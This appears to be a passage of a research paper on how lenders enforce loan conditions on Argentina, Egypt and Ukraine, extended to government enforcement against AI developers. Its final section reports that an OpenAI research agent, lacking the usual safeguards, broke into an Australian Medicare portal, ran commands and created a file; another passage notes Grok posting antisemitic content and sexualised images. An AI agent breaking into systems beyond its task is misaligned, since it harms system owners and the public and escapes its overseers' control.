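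| Period | Attitude of the US government | Debt to the IMF | Argentina's performance | What the IMF did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Reluctant to lend more | About 14 billion dollars | Missed its budget target as the peg was failing | Refused to pay |
| June 2018 | Strongly supportive | None | New programme | Approved a record loan |
| September 2019 | Had backed Macri, who was heading for defeat | About 44 billion dollars | Passed its reviews, but then restricted purchases of dollars | Held back a payment |
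| 2022 and 2023 | Cooler towards the government, but supported the loan | Over 40 billion dollars | Missed several targets, partly because of drought | Granted waivers |
| 2025 and 2026 | Strongly supportive | 57 billion dollars by April 2026 | Met its main budget targets, missed its reserves targets | Granted waivers |

The level of American support fits the refusal of 2001 and the record loan of 2018 well. It explains the waivers less well, because Fernández also received them while courting Russia. Washington may still have favoured leniency then, since the Biden administration had supported the 2022 loan, perhaps to keep Argentina from defaulting or turning to China. But if the United States supports waivers for both friendly and unfriendly Argentine governments, its liking for Milei cannot be the main reason for them.

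Argentina's debt to the IMF could explain why the waivers continued under different presidents. In April 2026 Argentina owed over 57 billion dollars, or 34.5 percent of the IMF's outstanding loans, according to MercoPress (2026). The IMF's figures show that this was the full amount drawn under the 2022 and 2025 loans, so Argentina had not yet repaid any of the principal.

Because Argentina owes the IMF so much, withholding even a small payment could be expensive for the lender. If withholding $1 billion made Argentina 2 percentage points more likely to stop repaying the $57 billion it owes, the expected amount unpaid would rise by $1.14 billion, more than the IMF had withheld. The IMF would then have a reason to pay even if no shareholder cared about Milei. It has usually recovered overdue money eventually, as it did from Argentina after 2001, but a long delay by such a large debtor would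 still be a serious problem.

Argentina is also due to pay the IMF more than it receives. It had about 3.6 billion dollars in payments due from late April to December 2026, while the second and third reviews would bring in about 1.9 billion. The amount due rises to about 7.6 billion in 2027 and 11.4 billion in 2030. IMF staff say Argentina's ability to repay is subject to "exceptional risks". They do not give this as a reason for a waiver, but they would be unlikely to do so in a public document, since the IMF's rules do not allow a waiver just because the borrower owes a lot.

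Argentina's existing debt cannot explain all of the IMF's decisions, however. Argentina owed the IMF nothing when it received the record loan in 2018. In September 2019 the IMF held back a payment even though it had 44 billion dollars at stake. In 2025 it went beyond refinancing the old debt and increased its exposure by about a third. A lender worried only about its existing loans might have lent just enough to cover the repayments. The extra lending suggests that the IMF's management believed in Milei's programme, that the United States wanted it to go ahead, or both.

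The case for real progress is stronger here than in most of the earlier episodes. Annual inflation fell from over 200 percent in late 2023 to about 32 percent in early 2026. Argentina ran primary surpluses in two consecutive years for the first time in nearly two decades, and by the government's figures the poverty rate fell from 53 percent in early 2024 to 28 percent in late 2025. It met eight of the ten structural benchmarks due by the second review and nearly met a ninth, closing 29 of 31 off-budget funds. The central bank was buying dollars rapidly when the board granted the second waiver, so that decision fits the IMF's rule on corrective action.

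But this progress did not fully excuse Argentina for missing its reserves targets. A government can cut its deficit and still run out of dollars, and the programme was supposed to prevent that. Argentina received the first waiver on a promise to rebuild reserves, then fell short by a much larger margin. The shortfall was partly due to the government's choice to put low inflation ahead of reserves. At the second review, the board also moved the deadline for a pension reform plan from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, after the next presidential election. This extension looks more like an allowance for politics than a reward for progress.

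Argentina's debt is the most likely reason its waivers have become routine, and American support is a likely reason its loans were so large. Progress made the waivers easier to defend, and may have been enough by itself to secure the second waiver. A borrower with the same budget results but without Argentina's debt or allies might have received that waiver too.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

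The 2027 presidential election could provide the best test of whether the IMF is lenient because of Argentina's debt or because of American support. If Milei loses to a candidate whom Washington dislikes, that support will fall quickly while the debt stays almost the same. If the IMF then kept granting waivers for similar breaches, that would suggest the debt was the reason. A sudden return to strictness would suggest politics, provided that the new government's policies were no worse. But they may be worse, because such a president would probably also spend more.

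The third review may help show sooner whether Argentina's progress explains the board's decisions. The budget was the main evidence of progress, so that explanation will be weaker if Argentina missed its June budget target and the board pays anyway. It will be stronger if Argentina met the target without help from the reduction made in May.

Researchers could also compare Argentina with other borrowers that missed a reserves target by a similar share of their loan. Some of these governments will owe the IMF little but have strong American support, and others will owe it a lot without that support. Researchers could collect the figures from the IMF's staff reports, which now show, for many loans, how far each government fell short of its targets.

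The most direct evidence would be internal records of what staff first recommended, and of any contact between US officials and the IMF's management before July 2025 and May 2026. These would show whether anyone proposed refusing the payments and who argued against it. The IMF opens its board minutes to the public after some years, but pressure that succeeded before a meeting might not appear in them.

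## Egypt and Ukraine since 2022

Egypt and Ukraine are harder tests of loan conditions than Argentina, because the collapse of either would have been a security problem for Western governments as well as a financial one. Egypt borders Israel and Gaza and controls the Suez Canal. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. Lenders withheld money from both, and both made real concessions, but Egypt has postponed the reform that would cost its state and military companies most.

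### Fifteen months without a payment to Egypt

On 16 December 2022 the IMF approved a loan to Egypt of about $3 billion over 46 months and paid $347 million immediately, according to the IMF (2022). Egypt's main promise was to let the market set the value of its currency, the pound. The pound fell sharply in January 2023, but within weeks the government was holding it steady again.

The official price of a dollar was now too low, so people wanted more dollars than the banks could supply. Unmet requests at banks reached $7 billion to $8 billion, importers ran short of dollars, and a black market grew. Egyptians abroad had less reason to send money home through banks, which converted it at the official rate. Inflation reached 38 percent in September 2023. The IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt First and Second Reviews Under the Extended Arrangement* (2024), a staff report, attributes much of this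 to the fixed rate, along with slow increases in interest rates and continued spending on very large state projects.

The IMF completed neither of the first two reviews in 2023, and Egypt received nothing more from the loan for over 15 months. The IMF had thus suspended payments to a country that, by Stone's account, was almost immune from its conditions in the early 1990s.

In early 2024 Egypt's central bank raised interest rates by eight percentage points in two steps. On 6 March, the day of the second increase, it let the pound float, and the currency lost 38 percent of its value against the dollar. The same day, IMF staff announced an agreement to increase the loan from $3 billion to about $8 billion.

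The board approved this on 29 March and released $820 million. Before the vote, Egypt also had to raise petrol prices to make up for increases it skipped in 2023, and its cabinet had to approve a tighter budget. To check the exchange rate promise, staff looked at whether banks had cleared the unmet requests, whether the gap with the black market had closed, and whether banks were trading more dollars with one another. A government would find it harder to fake all three than to announce a new policy.

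The formal test was more lenient. The board combined the two reviews and judged Egypt mainly on figures from June 2023, before the worst of the inflation. Egypt had missed its reserves target, but the board granted a waiver because the government had since taken corrective action. Egypt had also met only 7 of 15 structural benchmarks. The IMF set new dates for most of the others and dropped two, which covered clearing goods through ports and digitising land records.

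### How far the war in Gaza explains the timing

The war that began in October 2023 made Egypt more important to Western governments, which could make the enlarged loan look like a political reward. But the war also hurt Egypt's finances, as attacks on ships in the Red Sea drove traffic away from the Suez Canal. Canal revenue in January 2024 was almost 50 percent lower than a year earlier.

Egypt had gone back to a fixed exchange rate about seven months before the war in Gaza started, so the war cannot explain why the reviews stalled. The war did not get Egypt paid immediately either. IMF staff opened talks in November 2023, but the board released no money until after Egypt devalued its currency.

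The war is a better explanation for the size of the new loan. IMF staff attributed the additional $5 billion to outside shocks and to Egypt's own delay in carrying out its promises, but did not say how much was due to each. The IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) puts the loss of foreign currency from the Suez Canal at $6 billion in 2024 alone, more than the increase in the loan, so an increase of that size doesn't need a political explanation. But part of it did pay for the consequences of a broken promise, and an ordinary borrower might have had to bear more of that cost itself.

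Investment from Abu Dhabi probably influenced the timing of the devaluation more than the war in Gaza did. In late February 2024 an investment company owned by the emirate agreed to a $35 billion deal to develop Ras El-Hekma, a stretch of Egypt's Mediterranean coast. The company promised $24 billion in new money, three times the enlarged IMF loan, and would convert $11 billion already on deposit at Egypt's central bank into pounds. Egypt had received the first $10 billion by 1 March, five days before it let the pound fall.

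Money from a rival source seems to have made it easier for Egypt to comply, although such money usually weakens a lender's threat, as Hernandez found with Chinese aid in Africa. A government that frees its currency without dollars in reserve risks an uncontrolled fall, and Egypt now had enough dollars to meet demand. It could instead have used them to defend the old rate for a while longer. The IMF's offer of a larger loan may have persuaded it to free the currency, and so may the wishes of other lenders. Arab governments promised to leave $19 billion of deposits at the central bank until the programme ended, and on 17 March the European Union announced a package of 7.4 billion euros, most of it loans.

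No public document shows that the United States or a European government asked the IMF to approve the larger loan. Western governments had good reason to want it, but so did the IMF's staff once Egypt had done the main thing they asked for.

### Waivers and postponed sales

After March 2024 the IMF paid Egypt at every review, though often late. The table covers only the main loan. In March 2025 the board also approved a smaller loan under the Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which mostly supports climate reforms. The first money from that loan became available in February 2026.

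| Review | Board decision | Payment | What the board excused or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | March 2024 | $820 million | Waived the missed reserves target |
| Third | July 2024 | $820 million | Waived a breach of the limit on the government's overdraft at the central bank |
| Fourth | March 2025 | $1.2 billion | Waived two breaches and lowered the next year's budget target |
| Fifth and sixth | February 2026 | $2 billion | Granted a waiver, changed targets and extended the programme |
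| Seventh | July 2026 | $1.5 billion | Changed targets, and agreed to decide before some figures were available |
| Eighth and last | Not yet taken by late November 2026 | $1.5 billion if approved | Not yet published |

One of the two waivers of March 2025 looks routine. The central bank's lending to government agencies was over the limit at the end of December, but the agencies repaid enough in January and early February to bring the total back under it.

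The other concerned privatisation. Egypt's target for its primary surplus included the money it expected from selling state assets. This made the promise to sell them unusually binding, because failing to sell could cause Egypt to miss a performance criterion, not just a benchmark. In the second half of 2024 Egypt received nothing from such sales and fell about $1.8 billion short. The board accepted, as corrective action, a plan to reduce debt using $3 billion of foreign investment that had not yet arrived.

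At the same meeting, the board lowered Egypt's required surplus for the following fiscal year from 4.5 to 4 percent of GDP, not counting sales. Staff cited difficult conditions abroad and the need for more social spending, and kept the 5 percent goal for the year after.

An IMF team working on the fifth review left Cairo in May 2025 without an agreement, and in July the IMF merged that review with the sixth to give Egypt more time for reforms, as TimesLIVE's *IMF says Egypt makes mixed reform progress, cites state dominance of economy* (2025) reported. Nearly a year passed between payments. In February 2026 the board approved both reviews together, although the IMF (2026) acknowledged that the budget had again missed its target because the planned sales had not taken place.

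Egypt received about $2 billion for the two reviews combined. The IMF had delayed the money without reducing the total, and it extended the programme to 15 December 2026 to leave time for the remaining payments. The delay penalised Egypt only to the extent that it needed the money sooner. By then Egypt had $59 billion in gross reserves and foreign investors were buying its debt, so the wait probably hurt less than the one in 2023.

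The IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026), the staff report on those two reviews, describes a "stalled divestment agenda" and says little time remained to correct it. The board completed the seventh review five months later while still pressing Egypt over how slowly it was reducing the state's role, according to The New Arab's *IMF unlocks about $1.8 billion for Egypt after reviews*.

In November 2026, IMF staff and Egypt's government agreed on the final review. EconoTimes' *IMF Egypt Deal Could Make $2.3 Billion Available After Board Vote* (2026) reports that Egypt had beaten its September targets for the primary surplus and tax revenue. *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the prime minister expected the board to meet before mid-December. If the board approves, Egypt will have drawn roughly the whole enlarged loan, and the IMF will have no later payment under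 this programme to use as leverage for the remaining sales.

### What Egypt conceded and what the IMF excused

Egypt gave most ground on the exchange rate, interest rates and the budget.

| Area | What Egypt did | What it put off or the IMF excused |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | Let the pound fall by 38 percent and kept the gap with the black market closed | The missed reserves target of June 2023 |
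| Interest rates | Raised them by eight percentage points in early 2024 | Slow increases in 2023 |
| Budget | Cut spending in 2023/24 to reach a surplus of 2.5 percent of GDP before interest, excluding asset sales | Two shortfalls caused by missing sales, and a lower target for 2025/26 |
| Fuel prices | Raised them in 2024 and again in 2026 | Several increases due in 2023, which it made up later |
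| State companies | Sold stakes in five by January 2024 and abolished some of their tax privileges | Most of the later sales |

In early 2025 IMF staff judged that Egypt had met the benchmark on a flexible exchange rate, but they also observed that the pound moved much less from day to day than the currencies of similar countries. They had no evidence that the central bank was intervening to control it. A better test came in 2026, when war involving Iran led foreign investors to pull money out of Egyptian debt. The government let the pound fall, and the IMF credited the flexible rate with absorbing the shock, according to Al Manassa's *IMF moves Egypt closer to new disbursement, keeping focus on debt reduction* (2026).

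Selling state companies threatens powerful people more directly. IMF staff counted 97 military-owned companies, most of them in industry, and warned in 2024 that vested interests might resist reform. The Middle East Institute says that state and military firms benefit from tax exemptions, cheaper labour and access to prime land, and that the IMF has recommended a smaller role for the state since 2016.

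Delays in selling companies also have ordinary causes. A government can free its currency in a day, but to sell a company it needs a buyer and an acceptable price. IMF staff accepted that the currency shortage and the war had disrupted sales in 2023, and they supported a slower approach that would prepare whole sectors for sale. By 2026, however, the currency shortage had been over for two years, which weakened this explanation.

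As with Argentina, the IMF had its own money to protect. In March 2024 Egypt was its third-largest debtor and was due to repay about $10 billion on earlier IMF loans over the two fiscal years to June 2025, while it would receive about $4 billion from the new one. The March 2024 staff report, on which the board was about to vote, describes the lender's side of the commitment problem more openly than the report on Argentina's second review. Staff warned that a failed programme would damage the IMF's reputation, and also that failing to complete the review might lead Egypt to fall behind on its payments.

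### A new IMF rule for Ukraine

Before 2023 the IMF had no good way to make a large conditional loan to a country fighting a major war. Its staff have to judge whether the borrower can repay, and nobody could predict how long the war in Ukraine would last or how much of the economy it would destroy. In 2022 the IMF gave Ukraine two emergency loans, which carry few conditions, totalling about $2.7 billion. That December it began a short monitoring programme that set targets but provided no money, which let Ukraine show that it could meet conditions in wartime.

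In March 2023 the IMF's board changed its rules to allow full programmes under "exceptionally high uncertainty". The borrower's troubles must come from outside shocks that its own policies cannot control, and the range of possible outcomes must be unusually wide. Other governments can then commit in advance to provide more money or debt relief if things go badly, so that the IMF can expect repayment even in a bad scenario.

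Like the Greek exemption of 2010, the change formally applied to every member but came just before a loan that needed it. In 2010, however, the IMF lent despite doubts about Greece's debt, while in 2023 governments friendly to Ukraine took on much of the risk. Private creditors also contributed in August 2024, when holders of about $20 billion of Ukraine's bonds accepted losses.

Two weeks after the rule change, the board approved a four-year loan of $15.6 billion. By the end of June 2025, it had completed eight reviews, usually about three months apart, and paid out $10.6 billion. Ukraine generally met its numerical targets, helped by foreign aid that flowed into the central bank's reserves and covered much of the budget deficit.

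Ukraine was less punctual with laws and appointments. In October 2024 its parliament raised the wartime tax on personal incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent, an increase the IMF programme relied on, but President Volodymyr Zelensky did not sign the law for seven weeks. In July 2025 the government rejected the candidate an independent panel had chosen to run the Economic Security Bureau, which investigates economic crime. The IMF had made this appointment a benchmark for the end of July, but the government did not appoint the candidate until 6 August.

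The war lasted longer than the programme had assumed, so in February 2026 the board replaced it with a new four-year loan of about $8.1 billion. Taxes are a larger part of the new loan's conditions. The plan IMF staff announced the previous November included taxing income earned through digital platforms, closing a customs loophole for imported consumer goods, and removing exemptions from value-added tax. These measures would fall on many small traders and shoppers during a war, so they are a harder test than a reserves target that donors help to meet. The comparison with Egypt below uses Ukraine's record only up to the approval of this loan, and later developments on the tax measures could change it.

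### Paying for the reforms that were finished

When the European Union lends to Ukraine, it instead attaches a share of the money to each required reform. Its Ukraine Facility, set up in 2024, offers up to 50 billion euros over four years, and much of that depends on a long list of reforms with quarterly deadlines. If Ukraine misses a deadline, the EU withholds that reform's share and pays the rest. Ukraine then normally has twelve months to finish the reform and collect the money.

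The fourth instalment, in August 2025, would have been about 4.5 billion euros, but Ukraine had completed only 13 of the 16 steps due, so the EU paid a little over 3 billion. The missing steps were a reform of the agency that manages assets seized from criminals, the selection of judges for the anti-corruption court, and a law on how central government supervises local authorities. When the EU approved the fifth instalment in November, it also paid for one step left over from the fourth.

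A version of the invented example from the section on Africa shows when this method helps. In the original, the lender could gain 10 units by holding out but lost 4 for each month it withheld money from an important borrower, so it could threaten to withhold the money for only 2.5 months. The borrower would lose 2.5 units in that time but gain 5 by breaking the condition.

If the lender withholds only a third of the money, and its own losses also fall to a third of the original rate, or about 1.33 units a month, it can hold out for 7.5 months. But the borrower now loses only a third of a unit each month, so its total loss over that time is still 2.5 units.

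Partial payment works better only if it cuts the lender's losses by more than it cuts the penalty. This is plausible for Ukraine, because withholding everything might leave the state unable to pay salaries and pensions, while withholding a third of one instalment would not. If its loss falls to 0.5 units a month, the lender can hold out for 20 months. The borrower would lose 6.7 units over that time, so it complies.

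A weakness of this method is that a government can refuse a reform it strongly dislikes, give up the money tied to that reform, and still collect the rest.

### Nine days in July 2025

On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that gave the prosecutor general, a political appointee, control over the country's two main anti-corruption bodies: the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, which investigates senior officials, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office, which takes the cases to court. Zelensky signed the law the same day. He argued that the agencies needed to be cleared of Russian influence.

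Protesters gathered in Kyiv and other cities that evening, in the first large demonstrations against the government since the invasion. EU leaders demanded an explanation and warned that the law would harm Ukraine's bid to join. On 24 July Zelensky submitted a new bill to restore the two bodies' independence from the prosecutor general. Parliament passed it by 331 votes to none on 31 July, nine days after the protests began.

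The bureau used its restored powers in November, when it revealed an investigation into alleged kickbacks worth about $100 million at the state nuclear power company. Two ministers lost their jobs, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home.

The lenders may deserve only part of the credit for this. No lender had yet withheld money over the law when Zelensky reversed course. The EU announced the smaller fourth instalment three days after the law passed, but it did so because of the three older steps. Zelensky faced crowds at home, a threat to Ukraine's bid to join the EU and a possible loss of aid, and any of these might have been enough. The protesters also had more influence because Ukraine depended so heavily on governments that agreed with them.

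### Which features went with enforcement

Comparing loan conditions within each country is more useful than comparing Egypt with Ukraine, because the two countries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. Within each country, the borrower's importance to the West was much the same for every condition.

| Condition | Pressure from lenders | Support inside the country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
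| Egypt's exchange rate | No IMF payment for 15 months, then new money from several lenders | Firms needed dollars, but a weaker pound raised prices | Egypt gave way in March 2024 |
| Egypt's sales of state companies | Payments delayed for nearly a year, then made in full | State and military firms stood to lose | Egypt postponed most of them |
| Independence of Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies | Warnings from the EU and others | Large protests | Ukraine restored it in nine days |
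| Ukraine's three late EU reforms | About a third of one instalment withheld | No comparable protests | Ukraine finished them late or left them open |

Small instalments do not explain why the IMF got the devaluation from Egypt but not the sales, because it paid in instalments of about $0.3 billion to $2 billion throughout the programme. Instalments may still be necessary, since a lender that has paid everything has nothing left to withhold, but they were not enough.

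Letting borrowers meet conditions late had mixed effects. Ukraine had a reason to finish overdue reforms because it could still get the money. Egypt eventually got the money for its delayed reviews without completing the sales. Late payment therefore encourages reform only if the lender insists on seeing the reform first. This is easier for the EU, which ties a sum to each step, than for the IMF, whose board weighs one failure against progress elsewhere.

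Several lenders acted together in both countries. In Egypt this probably helped with the exchange rate, because the IMF, Abu Dhabi and the EU were all offering money at about the same time. It did much less to speed up sales of state assets, which the IMF repeatedly said were too slow. Gulf investors were among the likely buyers, but the Ras El-Hekma deal alone gave Egypt more than six times as much new money as it expected from foreign buyers of state assets in 2024/25. This may have made the sales less urgent.

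Domestic support for the conditions explains the results best. Ukraine moved fastest where its own citizens were protesting, and Egypt moved least where the companies that would lose were part of the state. But the quick changes were also ones a government could make in a day, such as freeing a currency or repealing a law, while the slow ones needed buyers, judges or detailed legislation. Both explanations fit nearly every row of the table, so these cases cannot separate them. Egypt's fixed exchange rate was also failing on its own, and may have forced a change much as the rouble's crash did in Russia in 1994.

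Two countries and four sets of conditions can show that strategically important borrowers sometimes give way and that lenders sometimes withhold money from them, but not how often either happens or which feature is responsible. The EU's list of reforms for Ukraine could support a better test because it has well over a hundred steps, each with a deadline and a sum of money attached. Researchers could check whether Ukraine finished the steps worth more money sooner, and whether steps with organised domestic supporters were less likely to be late than equally complicated steps without them.

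## Whether customers and governments enforce against frontier AI developers

The lending research could apply to an AI developer if a customer or government has the right to punish it for breaking an agreement, but the enforcer's superiors value the developer for other reasons and the punishment would also hurt the enforcer. Suppose a defence ministry buys a model on condition that the developer reports security failures within three days, and the developer hides one. The official in charge can end the contract, but the minister may want the armed forces to have the best model available, and analysts who use it every day would lose it. The official then has much the same commitment problem as the IMF had with Russia.

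Stone, Kilby and the other researchers who studied the IMF and the World Bank looked at governments that borrow money. Applying their results to AI developers is an extrapolation that their studies don't make or test. There is also much less evidence on AI. Reinsberg and colleagues compared 668 IMF programmes, while the AI evidence consists of a few disputes from 2025 and 2026, most of them unresolved.

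### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, Albon (2025) reported that the US Defense Department had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop uses of AI in national security. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million.

The two sides then disagreed over how the department could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed in early 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors'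 use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

In these talks, Anthropic was more like the lender than the borrower. It asked for conditions and refused to drop them for an important customer. The dispute was about limits on the customer's behaviour, so the department did not punish Anthropic for breaking a safety promise.

The department describes the designation as protection, not punishment. Its case is that a military can't rely on a supplier that might restrict or alter a model after the armed forces have built it into their systems. That is a reasonable worry for any buyer, although a department with this worry could simply buy from someone else. Two courts have disagreed about whether the designation was lawful:

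| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A statute that protects the defence industrial base | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers federal purchasing broadly |
| Decision | Struck down the designation and an order that military contractors boycott Anthropic | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |
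| Part of the reasoning | The government's use of an Anthropic model suggested that its security concerns were not sincere | The department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a security risk |

Both rulings can stand, because the department made two designations under different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

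Other parts of the government kept buying Anthropic's models during the dispute. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for at least part of the year. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July. The Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the company was still a designated risk.

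The government punished a supplier that many of its own officials valued, and gave up some useful technology by doing so. This counts against the simple idea that a developer escapes punishment once it becomes important enough. But in most of the lending cases, the pressure for leniency came from shareholder governments that wanted the borrower to get its money, whereas here the defence secretary wanted the punishment. The closest parallels are South Korea, which had to accept harder terms because the United States wanted its markets opened, and Pakistan, which lost access to IMF loans after a nuclear test that broke no economic condition. In all three cases, the stronger party used its position to get something it wanted for itself.

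The designation may also have cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the company, told FedScoop that others might avoid doing business with it "for fear of becoming the administration's next target". Borrowers face a similar problem when investors downgrade them after the IMF interrupts their programmes.

### Government contracts with xAI

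The Defense Department treated xAI differently. In early July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a software update. Within a week of the posts, the department announced that xAI was one of the four developers it had chosen.

The department had not yet announced the contract when the posts appeared, so they could not have breached it. The department could have insisted that xAI fix the problem before it made the award, much as the IMF may require a prior action before it approves a loan, but the awards went ahead as planned.

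The civilian side of the government reacted more sharply, at least at first. In August 2025 Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had dropped a planned deal with xAI after the posts. Later that month Wired reported that staff had been told by internal email, on the White House's instructions, to put Grok back on the list of approved products as soon as possible. In September the agency announced a deal that offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each.

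If Wired's account is right, this is the AI case that most resembles Stone's account of the IMF. Officials imposed a penalty on technical grounds, and their superiors had it lifted within weeks. The superiors' motive is less clear. Musk had quarrelled publicly with President Trump in June, so personal friendship isn't an obvious explanation. The government did depend heavily on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has since taken over xAI. That motive would fit Stone's account, because it has nothing to do with how well Grok works. But the White House may instead have wanted agencies to have more models to choose from.

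Grok failed again around the start of 2026, when users got it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. In January, while several governments were objecting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would soon run on the department's networks. Australia's online safety regulator was still investigating the images in March. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT became available alongside Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Both had been accredited to handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026).

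The government had several ways to penalise xAI. American agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, without proving a breach, as long as they pay for work already done. The Defense Department could also have withheld the accreditation until xAI showed it had fixed the problem, a milder penalty closer to delaying a loan tranche.

A presidential order of July 2025 sets a more specific penalty. It directs agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the developer has not complied, the agency is to charge the developer the cost of removing its model. A chatbot that praises Hitler would seem to fail this standard. However, the order applies mainly to contracts signed after the government issued detailed guidance in December 2025, months after the first posts.

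The standard terms for civilian agencies were still unsettled a year later, so the government could hardly enforce them. The General Services Administration had proposed a contract clause for AI and then revised it, but Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected in August 2026, partly over the neutrality principles and partly because the clause might exclude open-source models.

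Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Both failures involved the public version of Grok, which takes requests from anyone on X, while the government buys a separate version for its staff. Officials may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the failures were weak evidence of how the government's version would perform at work. But a developer's public failures are also evidence of how carefully it tests its models, and a customer worried about reliability would want to know more before expanding its use of them.

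By September 2026 the Defense Department was doing more business with a developer whose chatbot had failed publicly twice, and had cut off one whose models other agencies were eager to buy. The companies differ in many ways, and two cases are too few to establish a rule. Still, a developer comparing them might reasonably conclude that demanding limits on military use is a greater commercial risk than a public product failure.

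### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

The Australian case involved an actual intrusion into a government system. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards on its public products. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and text messages.

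| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after looking back over billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
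| 15 September | Its staff confirmed that the portal was vulnerable |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and senior cybersecurity officials learned of the breach |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force |
| 10 November | The government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. But the agent had run instructions on the server and created a small test file there. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems.

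The government had little to enforce by contract, because it had not bought the agent. Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* describes OpenAI's first two federal contracts, both signed in 2025 for twelve months. The Treasury paid 50,000 Australian dollars for software, and the Commonwealth Grants Commission paid 25,000 for AI services. Even if both contracts were still running, cancelling them would have cost OpenAI no more than 75,000 dollars, and the Treasury contract was due to end at about the time of the breach.

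Australia also signs broader agreements with AI companies, such as an April 2026 memorandum with Anthropic. But the industry department's *About the arrangements* describes these agreements as not legally binding and without financial commitments. A company that broke one would damage its relationship with the government, but the government would have no legal remedy.

The Australian government had more power over OpenAI's plans for expansion. OpenAI had agreed with NEXTDC, an Australian company, to develop an A$7 billion data centre in Sydney. In a joint statement, *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, the ministers Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres welcomed the plan as a way to build local AI infrastructure and spread its benefits. Refusing or delaying approval would have hurt OpenAI far more than ending two small contracts. But it would also have deprived Australia of an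 investment that its ministers had praised, and punished NEXTDC for something it had not done. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had increased scrutiny of data centre approvals and of technology relations with the United States.

The government therefore had to choose between a threat that would have worked but harmed its own interests and one that it could easily have carried out but that would hardly have mattered to OpenAI. Lenders to important borrowers face much the same choice.

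The other possibility was criminal charges. In late September the government said it would pursue them if it could, but it had not worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. When a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

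The measures Albanese's government announced that day concern future incidents. The government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes another accepted recommendation, to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of AI safety incidents. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

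OpenAI's value to Australia could explain why it received a rebuke and not a penalty. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", but had earlier described the company as "constructive and open". The government's behaviour has other explanations that are at least as good, though:

- The law may not have covered the case. A hacking offence normally requires somebody to have intended the access, and nobody seems to have told the agent to break in. The proposal for a new offence suggests that the review saw a gap.
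- The direct harm was minor, in Albanese's own judgement.
- The government had made mistakes too. Its staff overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that it ordered departments to review their outdated systems urgently.
- OpenAI found the breach itself and reported it. A heavy penalty might persuade the next company to keep quiet.

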